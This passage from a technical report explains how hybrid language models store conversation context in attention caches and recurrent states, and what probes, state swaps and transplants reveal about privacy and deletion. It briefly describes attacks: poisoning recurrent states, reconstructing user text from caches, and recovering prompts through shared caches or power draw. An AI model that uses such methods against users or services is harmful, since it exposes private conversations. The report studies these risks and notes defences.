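A saved 5 KB residual vector directly gives the keys and values of only one layer, so the program has to rerun the layers in between to get those of deeper layers. Over a 20-turn conversation, peak memory fell from 103 MB to 42 MB, a smaller reduction than the ratio of 27 to 1 suggests, because the method keeps an ordinary cache for recent tokens. On Gemma itself, the layer-by-layer version of the method reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing, because the recomputation ignored the sliding window that 29 of the 34 layers use.

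Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache carries no additional information, which is true only for someone who also has the text or the residual vectors. Anyone who obtains the cache alone still has information about the conversation. An operator who deletes the cache but keeps the transcript can rebuild the same cache with one prefill. The same is true of a recurrent state.

### The recurrent matrix

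The simplest recurrent layer of the current type is attention with the softmax removed. Without it, the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. The layer can do this multiplication in a different order. It can first combine every key with its value, add up the results, and apply the query at the end. The sum doesn't involve the query, so the layer can keep a running total and discard the individual keys and values:

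> Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ
>
> output = Mₜᵀqₜ

M is the recurrent state. The term kvᵀ, called an outer product, is a table whose entry at row i and column j is the i-th number of the key times the j-th number of the value. Researchers call this design linear attention, although it is a recurrent layer.

A recurrent head whose keys and values each have 128 numbers stores the past in a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whatever the length of the text. An attention head of the same width stores another 256 numbers for each token.

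| Tokens processed | Numbers in the cache | Numbers in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 64 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |
| 131,072 | 33,554,432 | 16,384 |

For a very short text, the recurrent layer uses more memory than the cache. The break-even point in a real model usually isn't 64 tokens, because attention heads often share keys and values or compress them.

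A recurrent layer's state can include more than the matrix. Mamba layers also have a short convolution that combines each token with the few before it, so the layer keeps those tokens in a small buffer. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that a simplified Mamba layer could not recall any facts without this convolution. If a fact consists of a key token followed by a value token, the layer needs both at once to store the value under the key. To save or clear the whole state, a program has to include the buffer as well as the matrix.

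### Interference between memories

Suppose a layer stores two items in the same matrix M, where each key has two numbers and each value has one. It stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under the key (0, 1). These keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). M is now the column (10, 20). Reading M with the first key gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 10, and reading it with the second gives 20, so the layer recovers both values exactly.

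The layer then stores 30 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the other two. It adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the first number and 0.8 × 30 = 24 to the second, so M becomes (28, 44). The three keys now return 28, 44 and 52 instead of 10, 20 and 30.

A better update rule can reduce this damage but can't prevent it. The third key is 0.6 times the first key plus 0.8 times the second, so a read with the third key always returns the same combination of the first two answers. If those answers are 10 and 20, the third has to be 22.

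The same argument applies to a head of width 128. At most 128 keys can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The answers for those 128 keys determine the answer for any further key, so the layer can't store an arbitrary value for it without changing another key's answer. The purely additive rule does worse than this limit because any overlap between keys causes errors. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that this rule needs orthogonal keys. There can be at most 128 of those as well.

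### From adding to editing

Developers have changed the update rule several times to manage the limited space. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) writes the main versions in a common notation, which the table follows. The last column continues the example by showing what the three keys return after the layer has stored 30 under the third key. Perfect recall would return 10, 20 and 30.

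| Layer | New state | Recall in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | M + kvᵀ | 28, 44, 52 |
| Mamba-2 | αM + kvᵀ | 27, 42, 49.8 |
| DeltaNet | M + βk(v − Mᵀk)ᵀ | 14.8, 26.4, 30 |
| Gated DeltaNet | The DeltaNet rule with αM in place of M | 15.1, 26.2, 30 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | The DeltaNet rule with DM in place of M | 15.8, 25.7, 30 |

The example uses α = 0.9 and β = 1 at the third write, with no decay before it. D multiplies the first row of M by 1 and the second row by 0.9.

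Before each write, Mamba-2 multiplies the whole matrix by a decay factor α between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. This makes room for new items, but it weakens every stored item by the same factor, including those still needed for later predictions.

Irie and Gershman point out that the first version of Mamba has the same core update as the memory cell of an LSTM, a design from the 1990s, except that Mamba's gates depend only on recent inputs and never on the state. This lets a training program process all the tokens of a text in parallel, but it also means the model cannot perform some computations that an LSTM can.

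DeltaNet uses the delta rule, a method of error correction from 1960. The layer first reads the value the matrix returns for the new key, Mᵀk, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. In the example, the third key returns 22 before the write, so the layer adds 8 × 0.6 to the first number and 8 × 0.8 to the second. The third key then returns exactly 30, and the values returned for the old keys shift by 4.8 and 6.4 instead of 18 and 24. The factor β, which the layer also computes from the token, sets how much of the difference it writes. With β = 0.5, the third key would return 26, halfway between 22 and 30.

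The delta rule's advantage is clearest when a fact changes. Suppose M is (10, 20) and the first key appears again with the value 50. The additive rule would return 60 for that key, the sum of the old and new values. The delta rule with β = 1 returns 50 and leaves the second item at 20. However, the amount the delta rule writes depends on what the matrix already held, which complicates removing a single write later.

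Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen models use, applies decay first and then the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention also does both, but gives each row of the matrix its own decay factor. One row might keep 90% of its contents over 100 tokens while another keeps almost nothing. In both designs, a single number, β, controls how much the layer erases and how much it writes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace β with separate controls for erasing and writing.

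An attention layer would keep the three pairs as they are. If it multiplied the dot products by 10 before the softmax, the three keys would return 10.4, 21.2 and 28.5. The small errors arise because the read gives some weight to similar keys, and sharper softmax weights would shrink them. A recurrent layer mixes the pairs when it writes them, so the original pairs no longer exist.

Every rule in the table lets new input change old contents, so a recurrent layer is also open to misuse. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) showed that some inputs can overwrite much of a recurrent state.

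### How much a recurrent state can recall

A language model does not need exact recall, because it only has to pick the right token from a fixed vocabulary. An approximate value is good enough if it is closer to the right token than to any other. A layer can therefore recall far more than 128 items per head.

Researchers use synthetic tests of associative recall to measure how much a model's state can store. The model reads a list of random key–value pairs, then must give the right value when some of the keys reappear. Since the pairs are random, it can't have learned them in training. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models on this task and found that the number of correct answers grew in proportion to the size of the state. Linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192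 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. How they divided the state among heads made little difference. At those rates, a single head of width 128 would recall roughly 450 to 510 pairs.

The researchers then tested the prediction on layers of the size used in their language models, which should have recalled about 3,600 pairs each. Given 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and a linear attention layer recalled 3,018.

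Koren and colleagues derived a similar relationship from theory. In their account, Mamba works much like a hash table, a standard way of storing many items in limited space under shortened keys. The state it needs grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a simplified Mamba with one layer, the chance of recalling a fact is approximately

> Φ( √(nd / (F + n)) − √(2 ln V) )

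where n is the width of the state, d the width of the token vectors, F the number of facts and V the size of the vocabulary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With n and d both at 128 and a vocabulary of 32,768, the formula gives 98% for 250 facts, 71% for 500 and 23% for 1,000. There is no sharp point at which the memory is full. Each additional fact makes all the others a little less reliable.

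This formula depends on how Mamba works, but Koren and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to any model with a state of fixed size. Specifying one of 32,768 values takes 15 bits. A matrix of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each has 262,144 bits, so it can't reliably hold more than about 17,500 such facts, whatever the update rule. Trained models hold far fewer, and better designs could in principle recall much more from the same space.

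The theory strictly applies only to the simplified model, but full Mamba layers followed the same curve after the researchers fitted a constant. The experiments report the best of several training runs, so they show what a layer of a given size can do, and a typical run may do worse. Released Mamba-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters behaved roughly as expected. Their recall fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

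### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

A language model may recall much less than its state allows. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary web text, identical except for the type of layer. They gave each model a passage followed by a second copy of it, and measured how often the model predicted the next token of the copy. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the attention model was right 95.4% of the time and the DeltaNet model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, the DeltaNet model did hardly better than with no earlier copy to consult, about 50%. (The attention model also fell, to 33%, but for a different reason. The passage and its copy were together longer than any text it had seen in training.)

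After some training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size, so the state had always been large enough, but the model had not learned to use it. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because a model could predict only 1.7% of the tokens in the web text by looking up a rare phrase from earlier. However, training on copying alone badly damaged the model's general ability, and its accuracy when there was no earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. A milder method, which repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context, closed most of the gap with a small loss in general performance.

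The update rule affects which parts of a text a recurrent layer retains. In single-layer copying tests, the layers that use the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Plain linear attention was slightly more accurate at the beginning. Kimi Delta Attention did worst, copying 48.5% of 4,096 random tokens correctly compared with 90.4% for DeltaNet, because many of its rows still decayed after training. In the language models, it was the best recurrent layer overall on the recall benchmarks, so a ranking from synthetic tests may not hold for a deployed model.

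Recall also depends heavily on the prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether models would use a document by changing the answer it gave to a trivia question. When they asked the original question, the attention model gave the replacement answer 16.4% of the time and the Kimi Delta Attention model 14.4%. When they instead supplied the four words preceding the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. Someone who had asked only the original question would have concluded that both models mostly ignored the document and performed about equally well. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the state.

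### Mixing the two kinds of layer

A hybrid model needs only a few attention layers to recover most of the lost recall. For *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 models with six types of recurrent layer and different proportions of attention layers. The recall results come from the 36 models with 1.3 billion parameters, because the other 36, with 340 million, recalled too little for a useful comparison.

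Reducing the number of recurrent layers per attention layer from 24 to 3 nearly doubled scores on RULER, a set of tests of recall from long texts, but changed general language performance by less than 1%. At a ratio of 3 to 1, most designs came close to a pure transformer on recall, and a few did better. Recurrent layers with a fixed decay factor, which can't adjust to the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. Wang and colleagues recommend between 3 and 6 recurrent layers per attention layer, which would make the cache 4 to 7 times smaller than a pure transformer's.

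These models were small, the texts were at most 4,096 tokens long, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds at a larger scale. But much larger models have similar proportions. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and GLM-5.3-Flash all have about three recurrent layers per attention layer, so about a quarter of their layers still keep separate entries for past tokens.

Other designs put a small exact memory next to the recurrent matrix in each layer. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) keeps the 64 tokens that caused the largest changes to the matrix, however long ago they appeared, instead of the most recent tokens. Under the delta rule, a large change means that the matrix's prediction of the token's value was poor and that the layer wrote much of the correction. In a model of 340 million parameters, this design improved both general language performance and recall from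 long texts, and used about 5% more memory. A design by He and Garner trains a small network to select which entries to keep.

An engineer can work out from the length of the text which tokens a sliding window still holds. In designs like these two, which tokens remain also depends on the content. An unusual name or number may stay in the exact memory long after the ordinary sentences around it have gone, and unusual details are often the ones people want to delete.

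### The delta rule as learning

The delta rule has a second interpretation, in which the recurrent layer is training a small model while it reads. The small model is the matrix M. Its task is to return the value v when it receives the key k, and its error on the current token is half the squared distance between the value it returns and the right one:

> L(M) = ½‖Mᵀk − v‖²

Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural network training, reduces an error by moving each number a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. The gradient of L with respect to M is k(Mᵀk − v)ᵀ. A step of size β against the gradient gives

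> M − βk(Mᵀk − v)ᵀ = M + βk(v − Mᵀk)ᵀ

This is the DeltaNet update. In the earlier example, M was (10, 20) and returned 22 for the third key instead of 30. The error L was ½ × 8² = 32. One step with β = 1 changed M to (14.8, 26.4) and reduced the error on that token to zero.

Fast weights are numbers that a network uses like weights but changes as it reads. The ordinary weights, which change only in training, are called slow weights. According to Schlag and colleagues, the idea goes back to the 1980s, and in the early 1990s Schmidhuber built systems in which a slow network learned to program another network's fast weights by adding outer products to them. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does the same, apart from a normalising step. The slow weights produce the keys, the values and the step size, and the matrix M contains the fast weights.

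A model is still frozen when its fast weights change, as long as its slow weights stay the same. Cui calls the recurrent matrix a "test-time" parameter, which the model sets from the context and does not store during training.

### Test-time training and Titans

Some newer designs make the learner inside the layer more powerful. In test-time training (TTT), the state is the weights of a small model inside the layer, which the layer updates by gradient descent as it processes the input. If the small model is a single matrix and the error is the squared distance above, the result is the delta rule again. If the small model is a multi-layer network, reading the state means running the query through that network. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) notes that *Titans*, a related design, adds momentum and weight decay.

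Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step to keep old information from building up. Gated DeltaNet already does this, since its update rule first shrinks M by the factor α and then takes one gradient step on the current token.

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next one, so a surprising token continues to affect the memory for some time after the model has processed it. The layer needs a second array of numbers to hold the accumulated steps, and that array is also state. If someone restored the memory to its earlier values but left the momentum alone, the next token's update would put some of the old information back. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, found a similar problem in a small online learning system outside language modelling, where correcting only the weights left the influence of deleted data in the optimizer.

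A more basic difference between a memory with several layers and the recurrent layers of current hybrids is that the memory's gradient depends nonlinearly on its state. The earlier argument that a linear recurrent layer has only one resting point under constant input therefore does not apply to it. Such a memory could in principle hold information as an attractor does, so the information might not fade with time.

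In these systems, whether values count as state or weights depends on what the software does with them. A TTT layer can begin each session with a working copy of values set in training and stored in the released file, then change that copy as it reads. If the service discards the copy when the session ends, the copy was state, and restoring the original values removes everything the layer learned during the session. If the service saves the copy for the same user, it becomes a long-term record about that user in a form no one can read directly. If the service merges the changes into the weights that all users share, one person's information can affect answers to everyone else, and removing it becomes an unlearning problem.

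### Whether deployed models change their weights in use

The leading open-weight hybrids, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are frozen models in ordinary use because their recurrent layers update only the state.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed commercial model's weights change while it is in service, because an update could leave no visible sign in a single conversation. Public evidence doesn't show that any major language model service changes its trained weights from one message to the next, but it doesn't rule this out either. The practice is well established outside language modelling. For example, recommendation systems often continue to train on new clicks while in service.

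Some systems fall between a frozen model and one that learns from every message. A company can train on recent conversations and replace the model monthly, daily or every few hours. Each version is frozen while it runs, but a user's information can reach the weights of the next one. An auditor of such a service needs to know how the layers work, how often the weights change and whether user data goes into the training.

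## What can be read from an attention cache and a recurrent state

Anyone inspecting a store of session information can test what it contains, meaning what a suitable decoder could recover from it, or what the model uses, meaning how the model's answers would change if the store held something else. Some recent experiments on hybrid models seem to contradict each other mainly because they tested different things.

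### Content and use

Suppose a model's state is the pair (3, 7), and the model computes its answer to a question from the first number alone. Someone who reads the state can recover the 7, but replacing it with another number leaves the answer unchanged. The state therefore contains information that the model doesn't use for this question, though it might use it for another.

Researchers test what a state contains by training a probe, a small classifier, on states with known labels and then trying it on new ones. They have to compare its accuracy with a baseline, such as guessing. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information in a form this kind of classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it, since Mikulik and colleagues could decode past inputs even from untrained networks. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe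 or more training examples might still succeed.

To test whether a model uses a store, researchers remove it or replace it with one from another conversation, then compare the outputs. If the output changes, the store affects it. If the output stays the same, the model may not be using the store, or another store may be supplying the same information. Such duplication is likely in a hybrid model.

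### Removing one store at a time

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) introduced two interventions of this kind in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Their main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side in each layer.

In an intervention called split-prefill, the model first processes a context, and the program saves the resulting attention cache and recurrent state. The model then processes a question with both, with only the cache, or with only the recurrent state. The question passes through every layer as usual, so the conditions differ only in what the model carries over from the context.

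There were four tasks. In the dictionary task, the context listed 15 to 30 keys with their values, and the model had to give the value for one key. In the list task, the model had to give the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10 items. In the language task, the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and an English question followed. In the persona task, the context described a character such as a pirate or a detective, and another language model judged whether the reply to a neutral question was in character. The table gives the success rate as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

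| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both stores | Cache only | Recurrent state only | Falcon-H1-3B: both stores | Cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

With only the recurrent state, neither model got any lookup right in 600 attempts per task. Shorter dictionaries and lists did not help, so the state was not simply too small. Recurrent layers can learn to recall hundreds of pairs when trained for it, but these hybrids had apparently learned to rely on attention for such lookups.

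The language results were the opposite. With only the cache, the models almost never followed the instruction, although it was still in their attention layers and they could often report it. When asked which language they were supposed to use, Qwen3.5-9B with only the cache gave the language's English name 90% of the time and its name in the language itself 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time.

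An answer like "Français" both obeys the instruction and correctly reports it, so this test separates reporting from obeying less cleanly than the dictionary task separates the two stores. With only the recurrent state, the largest model tested, Falcon-H1-34B, gave the English name 65% of the time in a single run with 20 languages.

Afendulev and colleagues repeated the four main tasks on seven more models. The lookup result held almost perfectly. Kimi Linear, for example, scored 94% on the dictionary task with only the cache and 0% with only the recurrent state. The behaviour result was less uniform. Falcon-H1-34B scored 41% on the language task with only the recurrent state and 25% with only the cache, but on the persona task the cache did better, at 33% compared with 18%.

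### Combining stores from two conversations

Split-prefill has an acknowledged weakness. The two stores normally change together at every token, so training never prepared the model for a full cache and an empty recurrent state. Part of the drop in performance could come from this mismatch, even if the remaining store contained useful information.

Their other intervention, state-swap, leaves neither store empty. Suppose context A gives the value "river" for a key and includes an instruction to answer in French, while context B gives "stone" for the same key and includes an instruction to answer in German. The program combines A's cache with B's recurrent state, and the model then answers a question about the key. If the cache supplies the value and the recurrent state sets the language, the answer should be a German sentence containing "river".

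Qwen3.5-4B answered with the value from the cache in the language of the recurrent state in all 600 trials, and Falcon-H1-3B did so in about 99%. No real conversation would produce this combination of cache and state, but both come from normal text, so the result is hard to attribute to an empty store. In the larger Falcon models, the value still always came from the cache, but the language followed the recurrent state less reliably. Both matched the prediction in 87% to 89% of trials for the 7B model and in 71% to 72% for the 34B model.

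Afendulev and colleagues ran into a software problem that could mislead anyone repeating these experiments. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the next input has more than one token, and start again from zero. A test meant to give the model only the recurrent state then gives it no context at all, and the model's failure looks like evidence that the state is empty. The researchers therefore checked that restoring the state changed the model's output scores. For one model, the change was exactly zero until they fed in the question one token at a time.

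### False recognition

The recurrent state did carry information about individual words. Afendulev and colleagues showed this with a yes-or-no test borrowed from research on human memory. The context was a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and the question was whether a particular word had been in it. The word was either on the list, absent but related in meaning ("sleep"), or absent and unrelated. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-4B answered yes.

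| Word in the question | Both stores | Cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the list | 97% | 71% | 98% |
| Absent but related | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Absent and unrelated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With only the recurrent state, the model could distinguish listed words from unrelated ones, but barely from related ones. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern, falsely recognizing 89% of related words and 1% of unrelated ones. Falcon-H1-7B falsely recognized 99% of related words, but it was inaccurate in general. With only the cache, it also falsely recognized more than half of the absent words, whether or not they were related.

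In another test, the model saw a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" and was asked whether "sunlight" had been in it. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes 32% of the time, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts, "sun" or "light". Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state preserves features of the items but loses the links between them. Their single run on Qwen3.5-27B does not fit this conclusion well, since the error rate was about 50% whether the list contained both parts or only one.

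False recognition makes deletion harder to test. If an assistant has forgotten a pneumonia diagnosis but its recurrent state still holds a discussion of cough, fever and a chest X-ray, it might say yes when asked whether pneumonia came up. That answer could come from the related words, so it would not prove that the deletion had failed.

### How far the division of labour goes

The paper's title says that attention recalls and recurrence controls. Afendulev and colleagues say explicitly that this claim is about what each store causes the model to do. They did not train probes, and they do not claim that either store lacks the other kind of information. Their language test would contradict such a claim, because the cache contained the instruction that the model failed to follow.

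An earlier paper, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025), made the stronger claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the attention and recurrent parts work as separate modules. Removing attention from three hybrids (two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6) reduced retrieval to 0%, while keeping only 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

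*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) later traced the lookup through the layers and found that recurrent layers help construct the query, which attention layers then use to do the lookup. This is compatible with the split-prefill results because, in the cache-only condition, the recurrent layers still processed the question and could build the query from it. They lacked only the state carried over from the context.

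*The Key Handoff* (2026) gives the example of a ball that belongs to Alice, who is in the garden. To locate the ball, a model has to work out that it should look up Alice. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried the key for such a lookup to an attention layer, where a few heads matched it with the facts in the context. Retrieval sometimes continued after that layer. Writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer moved the answer toward that fact, and the effect depended on the key, not on the fact's position.

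So a recurrent state can influence how a working hybrid retrieves a specific fact, even though the state is rarely enough without the cache. Removing a fact from the attention cache alone may therefore not remove its effect on factual answers.

### Probing a recurrent state

Fu and colleagues directly tested what a recurrent state contains. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented conversations in which a fictional person had one of four private conditions and one of four secret words. The conversations also contained three rules for responding to certain commands, each with four options. The researchers saved the recurrent state after a fixed public exchange and before any question about the private facts or rules.

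The probes received 8,192 of the state's 4,718,592 numbers (0.17%), each reduced to an integer from 0 to 8, which discarded most of its precision. The probes were simple linear classifiers, trained on 384 people and tested on 128 others, whose conversations used different wording. The table gives the accuracy in two runs, each with its own test group.

| What the probe had to predict | Run 1 | Run 2 | Chance |
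|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| First response rule | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25% |
| Second response rule | 43.0% | 43.8% | 25% |
| Third response rule | 35.2% | 40.6% | 25% |
| Condition and secret word together | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |

The scores differ widely between rows, and only the private condition was easy to recover. But a low score is a poor guide to how much information the model has. In a further group of 128 people, probes identified the second rule for only 47 and the third for only 45, while the model followed those rules for 123 and 124. The model could use its whole recurrent state and attention cache, while the probes had only a small, coarse sample.

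In IBM's Granite-4.0-H-350M, a probe could also identify the condition 75% of the time from only 32 well-chosen numbers out of 5.5 million. In one run, these numbers were spread over 14 layers, whereas most of the numbers useful for a response rule were in the last two recurrent layers. Clearing a few layers might therefore remove one kind of information and leave another.

### What remains after the subject changes

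Fu and colleagues then continued the Qwen conversations with up to 24 turns about public matters and applied the original probe without retraining it. After 24 turns, when the conversations were about 950 tokens long, the probe still identified the condition for 42.2% of the people. In control conversations with the same public text but a different private condition, the figure was 21.1%. For the response rule, the corresponding figures were 45.3% and 25.8%.

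Accuracy was much lower than at the start, but some of the drop may come from the probe. The state could represent the same condition differently after more text, and a probe trained on later states might detect it more easily.

The recurrent layers also may not have kept the information by themselves the whole time. The attention cache still held the private text, so attention layers could have read it during the public turns and passed the information to the recurrent layers above them. If an operator cleared only the recurrent state, some of the information might reappear there a few turns later.

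### Transplanting a state

To test whether the model uses the information in its recurrent state, the researchers ran 384 of the transplants described at the start of this report. Each transplant left a conversation's attention cache in place and replaced its recurrent state with that of a donor conversation, which had a different version of one response rule.

The measure was the shift in logits, the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens. The score for the answer that fitted the donor's rule rose relative to that of the original answer in all 384 cases, by 1.81 on average. A shift of that size multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6. Copying a conversation's own state back into it caused no shift. The average shift was 2.28 when the question came right away and 1.59 after 24 public turns, so the state continued to affect the model's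 choices after the subject had changed.

Transplanting only the last six of the 18 recurrent layers produced a shift of 1.76, nearly the full effect. Adding the small convolution buffers to the transplant made no difference in Qwen but increased the shift in Granite from 7.47 to 9.56. The effect sizes in the two models are not comparable because the Granite transplant came after the question.

### Personal attributes

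Fu and colleagues tested how well a probe can predict personal attributes, using 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors with known profiles. A probe that read 8,192 numbers from the recurrent state estimated an author's age with an average error of 6.56 years. Always guessing the median age of the training group gave an average error of 11.30 years. The probe was within five years for 47.7% of the authors, compared with 24.0% for the median guess.

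Probes also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than guessing. None was trained on the tested authors, so their accuracy came from general signs of these attributes, not from recognising individuals. Real people may be harder or easier to classify than synthetic ones, whose comments a language model wrote to fit a profile.

In controlled tests on their own equipment, the researchers also found that the power a device draws while processing a state can reveal some of the private information.

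### Facts that a probe can find but the model cannot look up

The two papers' findings are compatible because the recurrent state can hold the private condition in a form that a linear classifier can extract, even if the model cannot state it without the cache. Researchers train a probe, which is separate from the model, on hundreds of labelled examples to answer one question. In the split-prefill test, the model has to answer through the pathways it learned in its original training, and for lookups those pathways apparently run through attention.

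The tasks also differ in difficulty. Choosing among four known conditions takes 2 bits of information. The dictionary task required an exact word from an open vocabulary, and the state had to keep up to 30 such words distinct. A state that preserves the general meaning of the text could be enough for the first task but not the second. The probe's lower scores on the secret word fit this explanation, although no one has run both tests on the same model with the same facts.

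The transplant result is close to what Afendulev and colleagues would predict, since it concerned a rule about how to respond. It is not evidence that a private condition in the recurrent state changes factual answers. The best evidence for such an effect is the experiment in *The Key Handoff*, but there the researchers wrote the fact into the state themselves.

Suppose an operator tries to delete a patient's diagnosis by dropping the whole attention cache but keeps the recurrent state. The assistant will probably be unable to give the diagnosis when asked, but someone with access to the state might still infer it, and the diagnosis might still affect how the assistant replies.

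### Recovering text from an attention cache

An attention cache is easier to read than a recurrent state because its entries line up with the tokens of the text. A researcher can try to recover the text itself without first guessing what to probe for.

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who has both the cache and the model's weights can reconstruct what a user typed. The obvious concern is the service provider, or anyone who gains access to its storage. Even services that encrypt the connection to the user, or run the model in protected hardware, often keep the cache unencrypted outside that hardware, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service down.

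The most obvious method, calculating backward from the keys and values to the tokens, works only in limited circumstances. In many current models, the keys and values have fewer numbers than the vectors they come from, so the calculation has no unique solution. In deeper layers, it would recover only vectors that already mix information from several tokens. Luo and colleagues found other methods that don't reverse this calculation, so the more compact caches of newer models do not by themselves protect the text.

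They also proposed a defence that scrambles the cache with secret, reversible transformations. In their tests, it reduced the reconstructions to noise without a meaningful loss of accuracy and usually slowed the model by less than 1%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, studied an attacker with far less access, an ordinary user of a service that shares cached text among its customers. The user cannot see the cache, but can sometimes tell from the service's behaviour whether someone else's request began with the same words as their own, and can reconstruct prompts this way. Luo and colleagues argue that this is much harder when a system reuses the cache only in blocks of several tokens, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once.

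No comparable study has recovered arbitrary text word for word from the recurrent state of a released hybrid. A recurrent state mixes the tokens, and Fu and colleagues' probes recovered only the answers to questions chosen in advance. This mixing does not protect the text as encryption would, because anyone with the weights, the exact state and a short list of possible texts could run the model on each text and see which one produces the same state.

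### Implicit attention maps

With an attention layer, a researcher can look at the softmax weights to see how much each earlier token contributed to an output. A recurrent layer has no such weights, but it is possible to calculate equivalent ones. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this approach for Mamba. Under the Mamba-2 update rule, with its decay factor α, the output at token t is a sum over all the tokens j so far:

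> output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = (αⱼ₊₁ × … × αₜ)(kⱼ·qₜ)

The implicit weight wⱼ is large if the token's key matches the current query and little decay has happened since that token. For the earlier example with stored values 10, 20 and 30, the table shows what each layer returns for the first key, whose correct value is 10.

| Layer | Weight on 10 | Weight on 20 | Weight on 30 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
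| Attention | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 10.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 27 |
| DeltaNet | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 14.8 |

Implicit weights do not have to add up to 1, and under the delta rule they can be negative. The negative weight on 20 comes from the correction DeltaNet made at the third write. A map that showed only the absolute size of the weights would suggest that the layer was retrieving the 20, when the 20 is reducing the output.

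*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extended the maps to other recurrent designs and found that they looked similar to transformers' maps. The comparison used absolute values for the recurrent models, which hides any negative weights.

A map of this kind also leaves out the convolution before a Mamba layer's state and the gates after it. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes these steps and calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the layer's whole output. The paper tests the method on small models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens, where the correct source of each copied token is known. For Mamba-2, the best version of the method scored 0.86 out of 1 on how well its highest-ranked token pairs matched the true ones, compared with 0.49 for the older maps.

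Their calculation is approximate because one of Mamba's functions does not split exactly into contributions from separate tokens, and the error grows in deeper layers. When they retrained a model without that function, the calculation became exact, and the model translated German about as well as before. Developers could therefore make recurrent layers easier to inspect with little loss in translation quality, at least for small models and this task.

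### Tracing an answer back to its context

An auditor usually wants to know how a statement affected the final answer, which depends on all the layers together. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works across both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. It runs the model on the original text and again with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, and compares the probability the model assigns to the same response in each run. It then divides the difference among the replaced tokens. A token's share is positive if it supported the response and negative if it counted against it.

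The shares add up exactly to the measured difference. Ordinary gradients lack this property because they describe only very small changes. For example, increasing a from 1 to 3 raises a² by 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12. Liang and colleagues instead use the average slope between the two runs, which is 4 here and gives the correct 8. The method splits a joint effect equally when two quantities change together and their effects cannot be separated. This convention is reasonable, but another would give somewhat different shares.

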